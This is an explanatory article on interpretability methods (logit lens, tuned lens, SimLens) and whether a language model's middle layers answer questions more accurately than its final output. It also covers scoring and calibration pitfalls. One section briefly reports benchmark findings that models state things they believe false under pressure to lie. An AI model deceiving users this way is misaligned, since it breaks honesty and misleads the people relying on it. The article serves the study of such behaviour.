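# Whether intermediate-layer readouts are more truthful than a language model's final output

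## What is being compared, and three claims that are easily confused

A large language model passes the text of a question through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and decodes its internal state after the last layer into the answer a user sees, called the final output. The same decoding step also works, roughly, on the state after any earlier layer. It then gives an intermediate readout, which is the answer the model would have produced had the computation stopped there. The two answers often differ, and in several experiments the intermediate readout was right more often. The significance of these results depends on what the experimenters compared, because the same description is used for at least three different claims.

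### How a transformer builds a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then changes that vector layer by layer. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

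Each layer has two components. The attention block lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, never from later ones. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to what is already there:

h(ℓ + 1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

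Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector at one position after ℓ layers, and F is what the next layer adds to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. The hidden states after layers 20 and 48 therefore have the same dimension, and the later one equals the earlier one plus the updates from layers 21 through 48.

After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a score for each token, its logit. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v, the model converts logits to probabilities by

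p(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(w)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. For a question with a one-token answer, the state of interest is the one at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

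### The logit lens

In 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published a post called *interpreting GPT* on the forum LessWrong. It applied GPT-2's own decoding step to the hidden states of the model's middle layers, a technique nostalgebraist called the logit lens. GPT-2 wasn't trained to make those states decodable, yet the results made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right grammatical type, and around the middle of the network there was usually a "pretty good guess" that the remaining layers refined. nostalgebraist's explanation was that each layer only adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep all the states in one coordinate system, and that a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

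A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had used a similar technique. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, they applied the output layer of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to all of its hidden layers without further training. In most of the models they tried, the intermediate layers correctly recovered more than 80% of the tokens. But those tokens came from the input sentence, whereas GPT-2's middle layers produced guesses about the next token, which could be right or wrong.

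The post's plots tracked how highly each layer ranked the model's final output, so they measured how early the model reached that output, not whether it was correct. The post described what GPT "believes" after each step, which suggests that a model could in some sense have the right answer midway and then give a different one, but it did not show later layers overwriting correct guesses. Its examples do not favour the middle layers either. After the words "model with 175", the middle layers ranked "million" first and the last layers ranked a comma first, where the real text has "billion". In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the correct "plasma" ranked first only in the very last layers.

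Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) conjectured in *Overthinking the Truth* that a model given misleading examples "knows" the right answer even though it outputs the wrong one. To test this, they scored every layer's readout against the true labels. They called the pattern they found "overthinking", a term from earlier work on networks that stop early to save computation.

Suppose, for example, that a 32-layer model has to name the capital of Australia and only two tokens are candidates.

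| After layer | Logit of "Canberra" (true) | Logit of "Sydney" (false) | Margin | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 82% |
| 24 | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 32 (final output) | 11.0 | 13.0 | −2.0 | 12% |

The margin is the logit of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor. The readouts at layers 16 and 24 are "Canberra", while the final output is "Sydney". The last eight layers raise the logit of "Canberra" by 3, so they do not erase the true answer, but they raise the logit of "Sydney" by 6, which is enough to make it the output.

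The same four rows could have more than one explanation. "Sydney" may appear more often than "Canberra" in the model's training text about Australia. Or the prompt may have begun with a list that gave Istanbul as the capital of Turkey and Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil. In that case, "Sydney" correctly continues the pattern, which the middle layers had not yet incorporated.

### Three claims

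Someone who holds that intermediate layers are more truthful than the output may mean any of the following:

- (a) One fixed layer, the same for every question, is more accurate on average than the final output.
- (b) For many of the questions that the model gets wrong, some layer or other had the right answer.
- (c) A method that combines the readouts of several layers, without access to the right answers, gives better answers than the final output alone.

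Claim (a) holds if accuracy, averaged over questions, is higher at some intermediate layer than at the last. For multiple-choice questions, *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) defines accuracy at a layer as the share of questions for which the correct option has the highest logit among the options at that layer.

Halawi and colleagues have the best-known evidence for claim (a). They filled prompts with wrongly labelled examples and stopped GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, after layer 16 of 28. Average accuracy over 14 classification datasets rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, after a correction for how strongly the model favours each label across a dataset. With correctly labelled examples, stopping at the same layer lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. Claim (a) can therefore be true for one kind of prompt and false for another, so any statement of it should specify the kind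 of prompt.

Claim (b) lets the layer vary from question to question. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a version of it on factual questions with eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They checked whether the best score of the correct answer's first token anywhere in the middle layers beat the best scores of up to eight wrong answers of the same type. This test is easier to pass than ranking first in the whole vocabulary. Under the logit lens, the correct answer passed it in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model.

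Claim (b) can hold even when (a) and (c) both fail, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a model answers questions with two options, each correct half the time, and its final output is right on 60% of them. Suppose also that the readouts at five intermediate layers are independent coin tosses. Every fixed layer is then right on 50% of the questions, so (a) fails. The tosses carry no information about the answer, so no rule for combining them with the final output can get above 60%, and (c) fails too. Yet when the final output is wrong, the chance that at least one of the five tosses is right is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%, so (b) holds for nearly every error. With four options per question, the chance would still be 76%.

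Lucky hits are rarer than this in real models, because layers don't behave like coin tosses and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. But the calculation still shows that any figure for (b) needs a baseline for luck, which the wrong answers in Ruscio and Thompson's test are meant to provide. Even a figure well above the baseline would not establish (c), because using the right answer from layer 16 on one question and from layer 24 on the next requires a way to pick the layer before knowing the answer.

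Ruscio and Thompson found the same limit using a different approach. When they raised the correct token's support in the final state to the level typical of the model's successes, that token ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures. The edit requires knowing which token is correct, and they say explicitly that it is not a correction method.

Claim (a) partly implies (b), because a layer that is more accurate than the final output must be right on some questions that the final output gets wrong. Under false labels, GPT-J's full model had an error rate of 62.6% and layer 16 was 10.3 percentage points more accurate, so layer 16 must have been right on at least 16% of the questions the full model got wrong.

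Claim (c) can hold without (a), and its best-known example assumes nearly the opposite of (a). *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a decoding method of the same name that subtracts an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's, which favours tokens whose probability rises in the later layers. In the paper's motivating example, the model is asked for the capital of Washington State. The probability of the wrong answer, Seattle, stays high at all depths, while that of the right answer, Olympia, rises towards the last layer.

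When two tokens both survive the method's filter for implausible words, their new margin is the final margin minus the earlier one. In the Canberra example, subtracting layer 16 gives −2.0 − 1.5 = −3.5, so the wrong answer wins by more than before. The subtraction can correct a wrong answer only if the earlier layer favoured that answer even more strongly than the final layer does. Improvements in factual accuracy that DoLa makes in this way are therefore not evidence that the middle layers were more truthful, and if anything suggest that they were less so.

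### Accuracy and honesty

In these comparisons, "truthful" means agreeing with a reference answer, which is narrower than some established uses. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. A comparison of layers usually does not allow a model to abstain. It ranks a few candidate tokens and checks whether the correct one comes first, so it measures accuracy.

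Honesty is different from truthfulness. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. An honest system with false beliefs will therefore state falsehoods. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define honesty more precisely. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world, whether or not it is true. They prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system that is capable enough and well enough informed, but not in general.

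Measurements also distinguish accuracy from honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about a fact in neutral terms, took a consistent reply as the model's belief, and compared it with what the same model stated under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and were, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

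A gap between layers is a difference in accuracy. Concluding from it that the final output is dishonest would require showing that the intermediate readout is what the model believes, and agreement with a reference answer does not show that. *Truthful AI* proposes that a good account of a system's beliefs should predict its behaviour where it acts competently and should correspond to the computations that cause the behaviour. A readout could match every reference answer without meeting either condition. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, warn that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which the model may not go on to use. Ruscio and Thompson likewise decline to treat their measure as a belief state. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the concept of honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers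 have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

### Readouts and probes

In a separate line of work, researchers train classifiers, called probes, on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Probes and the logit lens measure different things, although their results are often presented together as further evidence that models hold information their outputs don't reflect. The logit lens uses the model's own vocabulary to show which token the model would favour at a given depth. Training a probe requires labels from outside the model, and tests whether a new classifier can learn to predict those labels from the hidden state. If a probe is more accurate than the final output, the labels may account for part of the difference, and the model itself may never use the pattern that the probe found.

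Ruscio and Thompson's results give a sense of the size of this problem. Besides using the logit lens, they trained a probe to pick out correct answers, and it flagged 27% to 31% of the models' failures as containing the right answer. An identical probe trained on randomly assigned labels still flagged 10% to 15%.

The tuned lens counts as a readout rather than a probe, although it too involves training. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) fit a correction for each layer, which is applied before the model's own unembedding. They train it to match the model's final output, whether or not that output is right, and use no truth labels. If a tuned-lens readout is right where the final output is wrong, training on the correct answers cannot be the reason, though it always could be for a probe.

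## Decoding a hidden layer: the logit lens, the tuned lens and their errors

Every intermediate readout depends on both the layer and the decoder. If the readout at layer 16 is wrong, the hidden state there may lack the right answer, or the decoder may fail to extract it. If the readout is right, the decoder may have supplied part of the answer. The measured gap between an intermediate layer and the final output can therefore change with the decoding method, and a common coding error can produce a gap where none exists.

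### A model with its last layers removed

Write N for the final normalisation, U for the unembedding and L for the number of layers. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the model's output logits are

z = U · N[ h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)) + F(h(ℓ + 1)) + … + F(h(L − 1)) ]

This holds exactly for any ℓ. Belrose and colleagues derive the logit lens from it by setting every later update to zero:

LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = U · N[ h(ℓ) ]

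After the last layer, no updates remain, so the logit lens equals the final output. At every earlier layer, the lens applies the unembedding U to a state that lacks some of the L updates, although in training the model applied U only to states that contained all of them.

The missing updates would do little harm if they averaged to zero over ordinary text, but they need not. If the later layers tend to add the same vector on every prompt, the model can come to depend on this constant correction, which the logit lens leaves out. In the Canberra example, the right answer led by 1.5 at layer 16. Suppose that the layers after 16 raise the logit of "Sydney" by 2 more than that of "Canberra" on every prompt. A decoder that included this constant would give a margin of −0.5 at layer 16, and the example would no longer show overthinking at that layer.

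*LLM Microscope* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both give the logit lens as U · h(ℓ), without the normalisation N. In many recent models, N divides the hidden state by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division scales all logits equally, so omitting it changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The gains differ between coordinates, so omitting them can also change the ranking, including which token comes first.

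### Bias, drift and echoed input

Belrose and colleagues measured how far the logit lens favours some tokens over others regardless of context. They averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a large sample of text, did the same for the final output, and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when they are equal. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens typically understated the probability of the tokens that the model actually predicts by a factor of 16 to 32. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times as large as the other, was 0.0068 bits.

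Belrose and colleagues argue that the sequence of logit-lens readouts does not record a belief changing as evidence comes in, although nostalgebraist had described it in the language of belief. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. But anyone who knows which tokens the lens understates at layer 10 can predict that their probability will rise by the last layer, and could make money by betting on that rise at the lens's odds.

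The logit lens barely works in some models. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. At the last position of a question prompt, that token might be a colon. A multiple-choice comparison would hide this failure because it ranks only the answer options, so one of them always comes first. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the logit lens to models that judge whether news is fake, and found that the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses only the last ten layers, partly because readouts from early layers can be poorly calibrated.

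The geometry of the hidden states also changes with depth. A few coordinates vary far more than the rest, and these outlier dimensions appear unevenly across layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two that dominate the statistics of every later state. Even when Belrose and colleagues removed them, the covariance matrices (which record how the coordinates vary together) gradually became less similar as the distance between layers grew, and they often changed sharply at the last layer, the one the unembedding fits.

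Outlier dimensions can also make a decoder look better than it is. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes a newer decoder from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, which estimates the average causal effect of a hidden state on later outputs. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes a version of this lens that seemed to succeed on a ranking measure. But its top five tokens were all filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 test prompts. The surviving weights came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

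These faults affect some claims about intermediate layers more than others. A constant preference for some tokens can turn individual wrong answers into right ones, so it inflates the share of failures for which some layer had the right answer. It cannot by itself raise a layer's average accuracy above chance on a balanced set of questions, because the preference stays the same when the right answer changes. Drift mostly lowers accuracy. Kongmanee (2025) points out in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* that poor logit-lens performance at a layer does not mean the right answer is missing there. The logit lens is therefore more likely to underestimate an intermediate layer's average accuracy than to overestimate it.

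### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected these faults in two steps. They first replaced the missing updates with a learned constant vector b(ℓ), which removes the bias, and then added a learned matrix A(ℓ), which maps the coordinates of layer ℓ to those of the last layer:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens( A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) )

The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to minimise

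average over text of KL( final output ‖ TunedLens(h(ℓ)) )

The tuned lens is trained on the model's pretraining data or similar text. Each translator, as Belrose and colleagues call the pair of A and b, starts as the identity map, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The trained lens had much less bias than the logit lens and assigned higher probability to the real next token in every model family they tried.

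A better prediction could still rely on features of the hidden state that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues also ran two causal tests. In the first, they found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens's output, then erased each one in the model by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, each erasure's effects on the lens and on the model's final output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they saw no direction that affected the lens much but not the model. In the second, they replaced the values along the most influential directions with values from a different text and checked whether the lens's prediction and the final output shifted the same way. In Pythia 160M, agreement was higher at later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

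Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, checked the tuned lens against an experiment that does not use it. On multiple-choice exam questions, the lens indicated that Pythia 6.9B first moves the valid options (A to D) to the top of its ranking and only then chooses among them. In the experiment, they copied a hidden state from a sentiment task, where the options are "positive" and "negative", into the same layer of a run on an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the first phase ended according to the tuned lens.

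Both sets of tests support the claim that the tuned lens shows what the model's later layers will use, but neither tests whether the model would have given the lens's answer if it had stopped at the layer being decoded.

### What follows from imitating the final output

The tuned lens is trained to minimize the average KL divergence between its readout and the model's final output. When the translator cannot tell a group of states apart, the readout that minimizes this loss is the mean of the final outputs that follow those states. For example, if half of the states lead to a final probability of 90% for "Canberra" and the other half to 50%, the best readout for all of them is 70%. A tuned-lens readout is therefore a forecast of the final output, based on how the model behaves on ordinary text.

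When a state contains little information, the best forecast of the final output is the model's average output, in which common words dominate. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early tokens. They interpret the early tokens as statistical guesses by the model. But a decoder trained to forecast the final output would produce the same tokens from an uninformative state even if the model were not guessing at that layer.

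The translator can also perform some of the later layers' computation. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, A(ℓ) has almost 17 million weights. Suppose the state after layer 10 identifies the question, and on ordinary text the later layers usually turn such a state into the right answer. The translator may then learn part of that step. Training uses no truth labels, but it teaches the translator to match the final output, which is often right, so the earlier readouts can gain some of that accuracy.

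A correct tuned-lens answer is less likely than a correct logit-lens answer to come from a constant preference for certain tokens, because training the lens largely removes that bias. However, it is weaker evidence that the model had worked out the answer by that layer, because the answer the lens gives may reflect what later layers usually do.

The tuned lens's error also depends on the type of prompt. On ordinary questions it should understate the gap, because it learns to copy the final output's habitual mistakes. If the model regularly ends on "Sydney" after states like the one in the example, the lens is trained to decode those states as "Sydney", even if the logit lens would have shown "Canberra". A gap that still appears is therefore stronger evidence. On unusual prompts the tuned lens can overstate the gap. Ordinary text contains few lists of deliberately false answers, so the lens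 gets little training on what the model does after one. It may predict the usual, correct answer from a state that already contains the signal to copy the false pattern. The tuned lens did reproduce the results of Halawi and colleagues on false examples in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, which the logit lens decodes badly. The pattern is therefore not peculiar to the logit lens, but the tuned lens may still overstate the gap on such prompts.

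Evidence on how the tuned lens copes with unfamiliar input is mixed:

- Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens*, trained a tuned lens on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It reached 70.6% there but at best 52.6% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where another decoder got 84.9% from the intermediate layers.
- In *LatentLens* (2026), which decodes the hidden states of image patches inside language models, the tuned lens made at most 1.8 percentage points more of them interpretable than the logit lens did, and did worse on three of four model pairs.
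- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) trained a tuned lens on BoolQ prompts and tested it on other BoolQ prompts, where it made little difference to the results. This was a small check with a single training run.
- When a language model has been fine-tuned, the old lens mostly still works. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference from a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

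A lens that better predicts the model's final output doesn't always describe the current layer better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the output. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens picked the best layer or nearly the best for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens picked a layer three away from the best, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at the best layer.

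The decoders also give different results on individual questions. Ruscio and Thompson fitted a variant of the tuned lens that predicts the last hidden state instead of the output probabilities, and compared it with the logit lens on the failures of eight models. Among the failures where at least one decoder found the right answer, both found it in only 36% to 59%, depending on the model. A claim that the model "had" the answer to a particular question is therefore much safer when both decoders support it.

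### Running the remaining layers on two tokens

Ma and colleagues avoid a learned map by letting the model's own upper layers do the translation. Their method, SimLens, runs the full prompt up to layer ℓ. It then discards every hidden state except those at the start token, which opens the sequence, and at the last token of the prompt, where the answer will appear. These two states pass through the remaining layers as if they were the whole text:

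[ h_start(L), h_last(L) ] = T( [ h_start(ℓ), h_last(ℓ) ] )

T stands for layers ℓ + 1 to L. The unembedding then decodes the second state as usual. Models use the start token as a stable anchor for attention, and accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues removed it.

In SimLens, the last position receives no further information from the question, the options or any examples in the prompt after layer ℓ. SimLens therefore estimates what the model would answer if it stopped drawing on the prompt at layer ℓ but still ran the remaining layers on the information already gathered. The logit lens skips those layers as well. SimLens has its own mismatch, because the upper layers were not trained to process two states taken from a longer text.

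SimLens finds answers at earlier layers than the logit lens. On ARC, its accuracy rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full model's by layer 18, while the logit lens only began to improve at layer 21. On BoolQ, at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, SimLens scored 84.9% and direct decoding scored 0.0%. Random guessing between yes and no would score about 50%, so the 0.0% almost certainly means that some other word ranked first in the vocabulary, not that the layer held no information.

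When each decoder may use its best layer, most of the advantage disappears. Ma and colleagues compared the two on three further models, scoring only the candidate answers:

| Model and dataset | Full model | Best logit-lens layer | Best SimLens layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 83.5% | 83.9% (layer 31) | 82.8% (layer 26) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | 63.0% | 71.9% (layer 29) | 72.1% (layer 18) |
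| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 92.8% | 92.8% (layer 28) | 92.9% (layer 27) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 85.9% | 86.3% (layer 27) | 86.9% (layer 28) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 90.8% | 90.3% (layer 35) | 90.9% (layer 31) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BoolQ | 83.7% | 83.5% (layer 34) | 84.2% (layer 28) |

SimLens's accuracy differs from the logit lens's by between −1.1 and +0.7 percentage points, so Ma and colleagues claim that it gives an earlier readout, not that it is generally more accurate. They had fine-tuned all the models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, so the figures do not describe the models as released.

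In five of the six rows, neither decoder beats the full model by more than one point. On BoolQ with Llama-3.1-8B, both do by about nine points. Because both do, a fault in one decoder probably doesn't explain the gap, although both figures come from the best layer, chosen after seeing the scores. SimLens also sends its two states through the same upper layers as the full model, so if the gap is real, the full model most likely loses accuracy because of what those layers take from the rest of the prompt.

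Differences of one percentage point mean little here. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a SimLens readout after layer 28 has no layers left to run and should match the full model. But the table gives 86.9% and 85.9%, which suggests that the two columns count layers or score answers differently.

### How much of a layer's deficit belongs to the decoder?

In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured decoder mismatch in another kind of transformer, TabPFN-3, which classifies the rows of a table after seeing labelled rows from the same table. They applied the model's own decoder to each of its 24 main layers, numbered 0 to 23, on 72 datasets. They then trained a separate linear classifier for each layer on half of the test rows and scored it on the other half. This matched readout does not require an early state to resemble a late one.

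| | Layer 2 | Layer 23 (last) | Gain with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own decoder | 80.4% | 87.4% | 7.0 points |
| Matched readout | 82.2% | 85.6% | 3.4 points |

With the matched readout, the gain from layer 2 to the last layer falls from 7.0 points to 3.4, but only half of that reduction comes from a better score at layer 2. The rest comes from a worse score at the last layer, where the model's own decoder fits well and a classifier trained on a few rows cannot equal it. At face value, the matched readout recovers 1.8 of the 7.0 points at layer 2, or about a quarter. If the new classifier loses as much accuracy at layer 2 as it does at the last layer, decoder mismatch accounts for about 3.6 points, or half. In either case, the later layers add accuracy that no change of decoder recovers.

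These proportions may not hold for language models, whose decoders choose among tens of thousands of tokens. The matched readout is also a probe in the sense used earlier, since it learns from true labels. But the experiment shows why a comparison needs the same decoder at both layers. Comparing a trained readout at layer 2 with the model's own output mixes the effect of depth with the effect of training. The same problem arises when trained readouts are compared at both layers and the second is treated as the model's answer.

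### Normalising the last layer twice

Decoder mismatch usually makes intermediate layers look worse than they are, but a mistake that Ruscio and Thompson found in an earlier version of their own work makes the final layer look worse instead. Common software returns a model's hidden states as a list, with one entry per layer. The intermediate entries are raw residual-stream states, but the last entry has already been through the final normalisation. A program that applies the logit lens to every entry therefore normalises the last one twice.

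If all the gains were equal, the second pass would change almost nothing, because the state already has the standard size. With unequal gains, the second pass applies each gain again. For example, if a state has two coordinates that both equal 1 after rescaling, and the gains are 2 and 0.5, the correct normalised state is (2, 0.5). If the unembedding row for "Canberra" is (1, 4) and the row for "Sydney" is (1.8, 0.2), the logits are 4.0 and 3.7, so the model would answer "Canberra". Normalising again gives a state proportional to (4, 0.25) and logits of about 3.4 and 5.0, so the program wrongly reports "Sydney" as the final output.

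Ruscio and Thompson compared both versions with the models' real outputs on 50 questions per model. Depending on the model, the state normalised once gave the model's own top token in 96% to 100% of cases, while the state normalised twice gave it in only 16% (Qwen2.5-3B) to 88%. After correcting the error, they withdrew a conclusion about differences between models. The error doesn't affect the intermediate layers, so a plot of accuracy by layer would show a sudden fall at the last point, which looks just like overthinking.

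*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* contains a similar anomaly. At the final layer of a Qwen model, its score for geography questions was 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with the tuned lens. Double normalisation may not be the cause. But after the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's output by definition, so the tuned lens should have nothing to correct. A large difference between the two lenses there is a reason to inspect the code, or to check whether the "final layer" is really the state before the last update.

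The safest procedure is to capture the residual stream just before the final normalisation, apply the normalisation once, and compare the resulting logits with those from an ordinary run of the model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) follows a related rule and normalises a vector only if it isn't already the output of a normalisation layer. The comparison should check the top token and the size of the logit errors. Correlation is too weak a test. In Qwen2.5-3B, the wrongly normalised logits had a correlation of 0.956 with the true ones, yet the top token was wrong on 84% of the questions. Perfect agreement is not always possible, because models often compute with rounded numbers. In Ruscio and Thompson's later runs on Qwen3 models, the largest logit errors were between 0.06 and 0.12, and every remaining disagreement involved an exact tie between two tokens in the model's own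 output.

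## Scoring the answer: calibration, answer format and benchmark metrics

After a decoder turns a hidden state into logits, an experimenter needs a rule for marking the answer right or wrong. For the same logits, the choice of rule can determine whether a middle layer seems to beat the final output.

### The whole vocabulary or only the listed options

Full-vocabulary scoring marks a layer right only if the correct answer has the highest logit of all tokens. Restricted scoring ranks the listed options and ignores every other token. The two rules use different parts of the correct answer's probability:

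p(correct) = p(any option) × p(correct | any option)

Restricted scoring depends only on the last factor, the layer's preference among the options. Full-vocabulary scoring also requires the options to have enough probability to beat ordinary words. Suppose a middle layer gives 20% to "the", 3% to the correct answer "A" and 1% to "B". Full-vocabulary scoring marks this wrong because "the" ranks first. Restricted scoring counts only the two letters, which gives "A" a probability of 75%, so it marks the same output right.

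*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to judge whether news articles were fake by answering "A" or "B". Under full-vocabulary scoring, accuracy on the original articles was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, because some other word usually ranked first. In later layers, LLaMA-3-8B reached 86.9% on one dataset. Under restricted scoring, which compares only "A" and "B", a layer with no information would score near 50% instead of zero.

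The study compares the two rules only at the last layer, and only on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The main results differed between the rules by at most about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, as one would expect if the letters hold most of the probability by that layer. This is little evidence about the middle layers, where the letters hold much less.

The appropriate scoring rule depends on the claim. Full-vocabulary scoring is the right test of early exit, because if a model stopped at the layer in the example and printed its top token, the user would see "the". Restricted scoring is better for testing whether a layer favours the right answer over the wrong ones, but its results mean little unless they are reported with the chance level, since some option always ranks first.

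Full-vocabulary scoring can also lower the last layer's score. A chat model may begin its reply with "The" instead of a letter, and even if it begins with a letter, that letter may not match the full answer that follows. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that the prompt matters. When they gave Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model, three worked examples, its chosen letter had nearly all the probability at the last layer. Without examples, the chosen letter had less, although accuracy was similar when they compared only the letters.

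### Calibrated accuracy

Even among the listed options, a layer may favour one for reasons unrelated to the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) documented this in the final outputs of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples in a prompt could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4% on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near the end of it, and words that were common in the model's training text.

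These preferences usually shifted GPT-3's output by a constant amount. With one prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive, but raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift without labelled data by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A", for which GPT-3 in one case gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability by its probability on the meaningless input, so that both labels scored equally on "N/A". The fake-news study uses "calibration" differently, to mean how well confidence matches accuracy.

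Halawi and colleagues credit this work for their measure, calibrated accuracy, but they estimate the shift from the dataset itself. With two labels, a layer's answer counts as correct when it gives the correct label a probability above that label's median over the dataset. With k labels, the threshold is the (k − 1)/k quantile, so with four labels the probability must be in the top quarter of that label's values. A layer with no information passes at the chance rate of 1/k.

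For example, suppose half the reviews in a set are positive and half are negative, and the log-odds are the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative". A middle layer has a bias of 3 toward "Positive", so its log-odds are 3 + 1 = 4 for every positive review and 3 − 1 = 2 for every negative one. It gives "Positive" a probability of 98% for the positive reviews and 88% for the negative ones, so it calls every review positive and has a raw accuracy of 50%. The median log-odds lies between 2 and 4, so using it as the threshold classifies every review correctly, and calibrated accuracy is 100%. Now suppose the final layer has no bias, with log-odds of +1 or −1, but gets the sign wrong for one in ten reviews of each kind.

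| Layer | Raw accuracy | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 50% | 100% |
| Final | 90% | 90% |

By raw accuracy, the later layers add 40 points. By calibrated accuracy, they lose 10, which would count as overthinking.

A fair comparison requires the same correction at every layer, including the last. If the middle and final layers had identical log-odds, correcting only the middle layer would create a 50-point gap between them.

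The classes must also be balanced. Suppose 80% of the reviews are positive and a layer ranks all of them above all the negative ones. Only half of all reviews can be above the median, so the remaining positive reviews, 30% of the total, count as errors, and a perfect ranking scores 70%. Halawi and colleagues assumed balanced data and sampled the labels in their prompts with equal probability.

The correction also needs labels that recur across questions. A thousand reviews provide a median for "positive", but "Canberra" may be the right answer to only one question in a dataset. Calibrated accuracy therefore suits classification and lettered options, but not most open factual questions.

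A calibrated score for the last layer doesn't describe the answers that users see. Halawi and colleagues report 37.4% accuracy for GPT-J under false labels, but that is after a correction that the model's actual outputs don't receive. A single answer in deployment has no dataset median to use as the threshold, so a developer would have to set it from earlier questions. The "N/A" method works for a single prompt, but *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows that it can introduce bias. In tasks that ask whether one text follows from another, putting "N/A" in both places makes the texts match, which biases the model towards "entailment".

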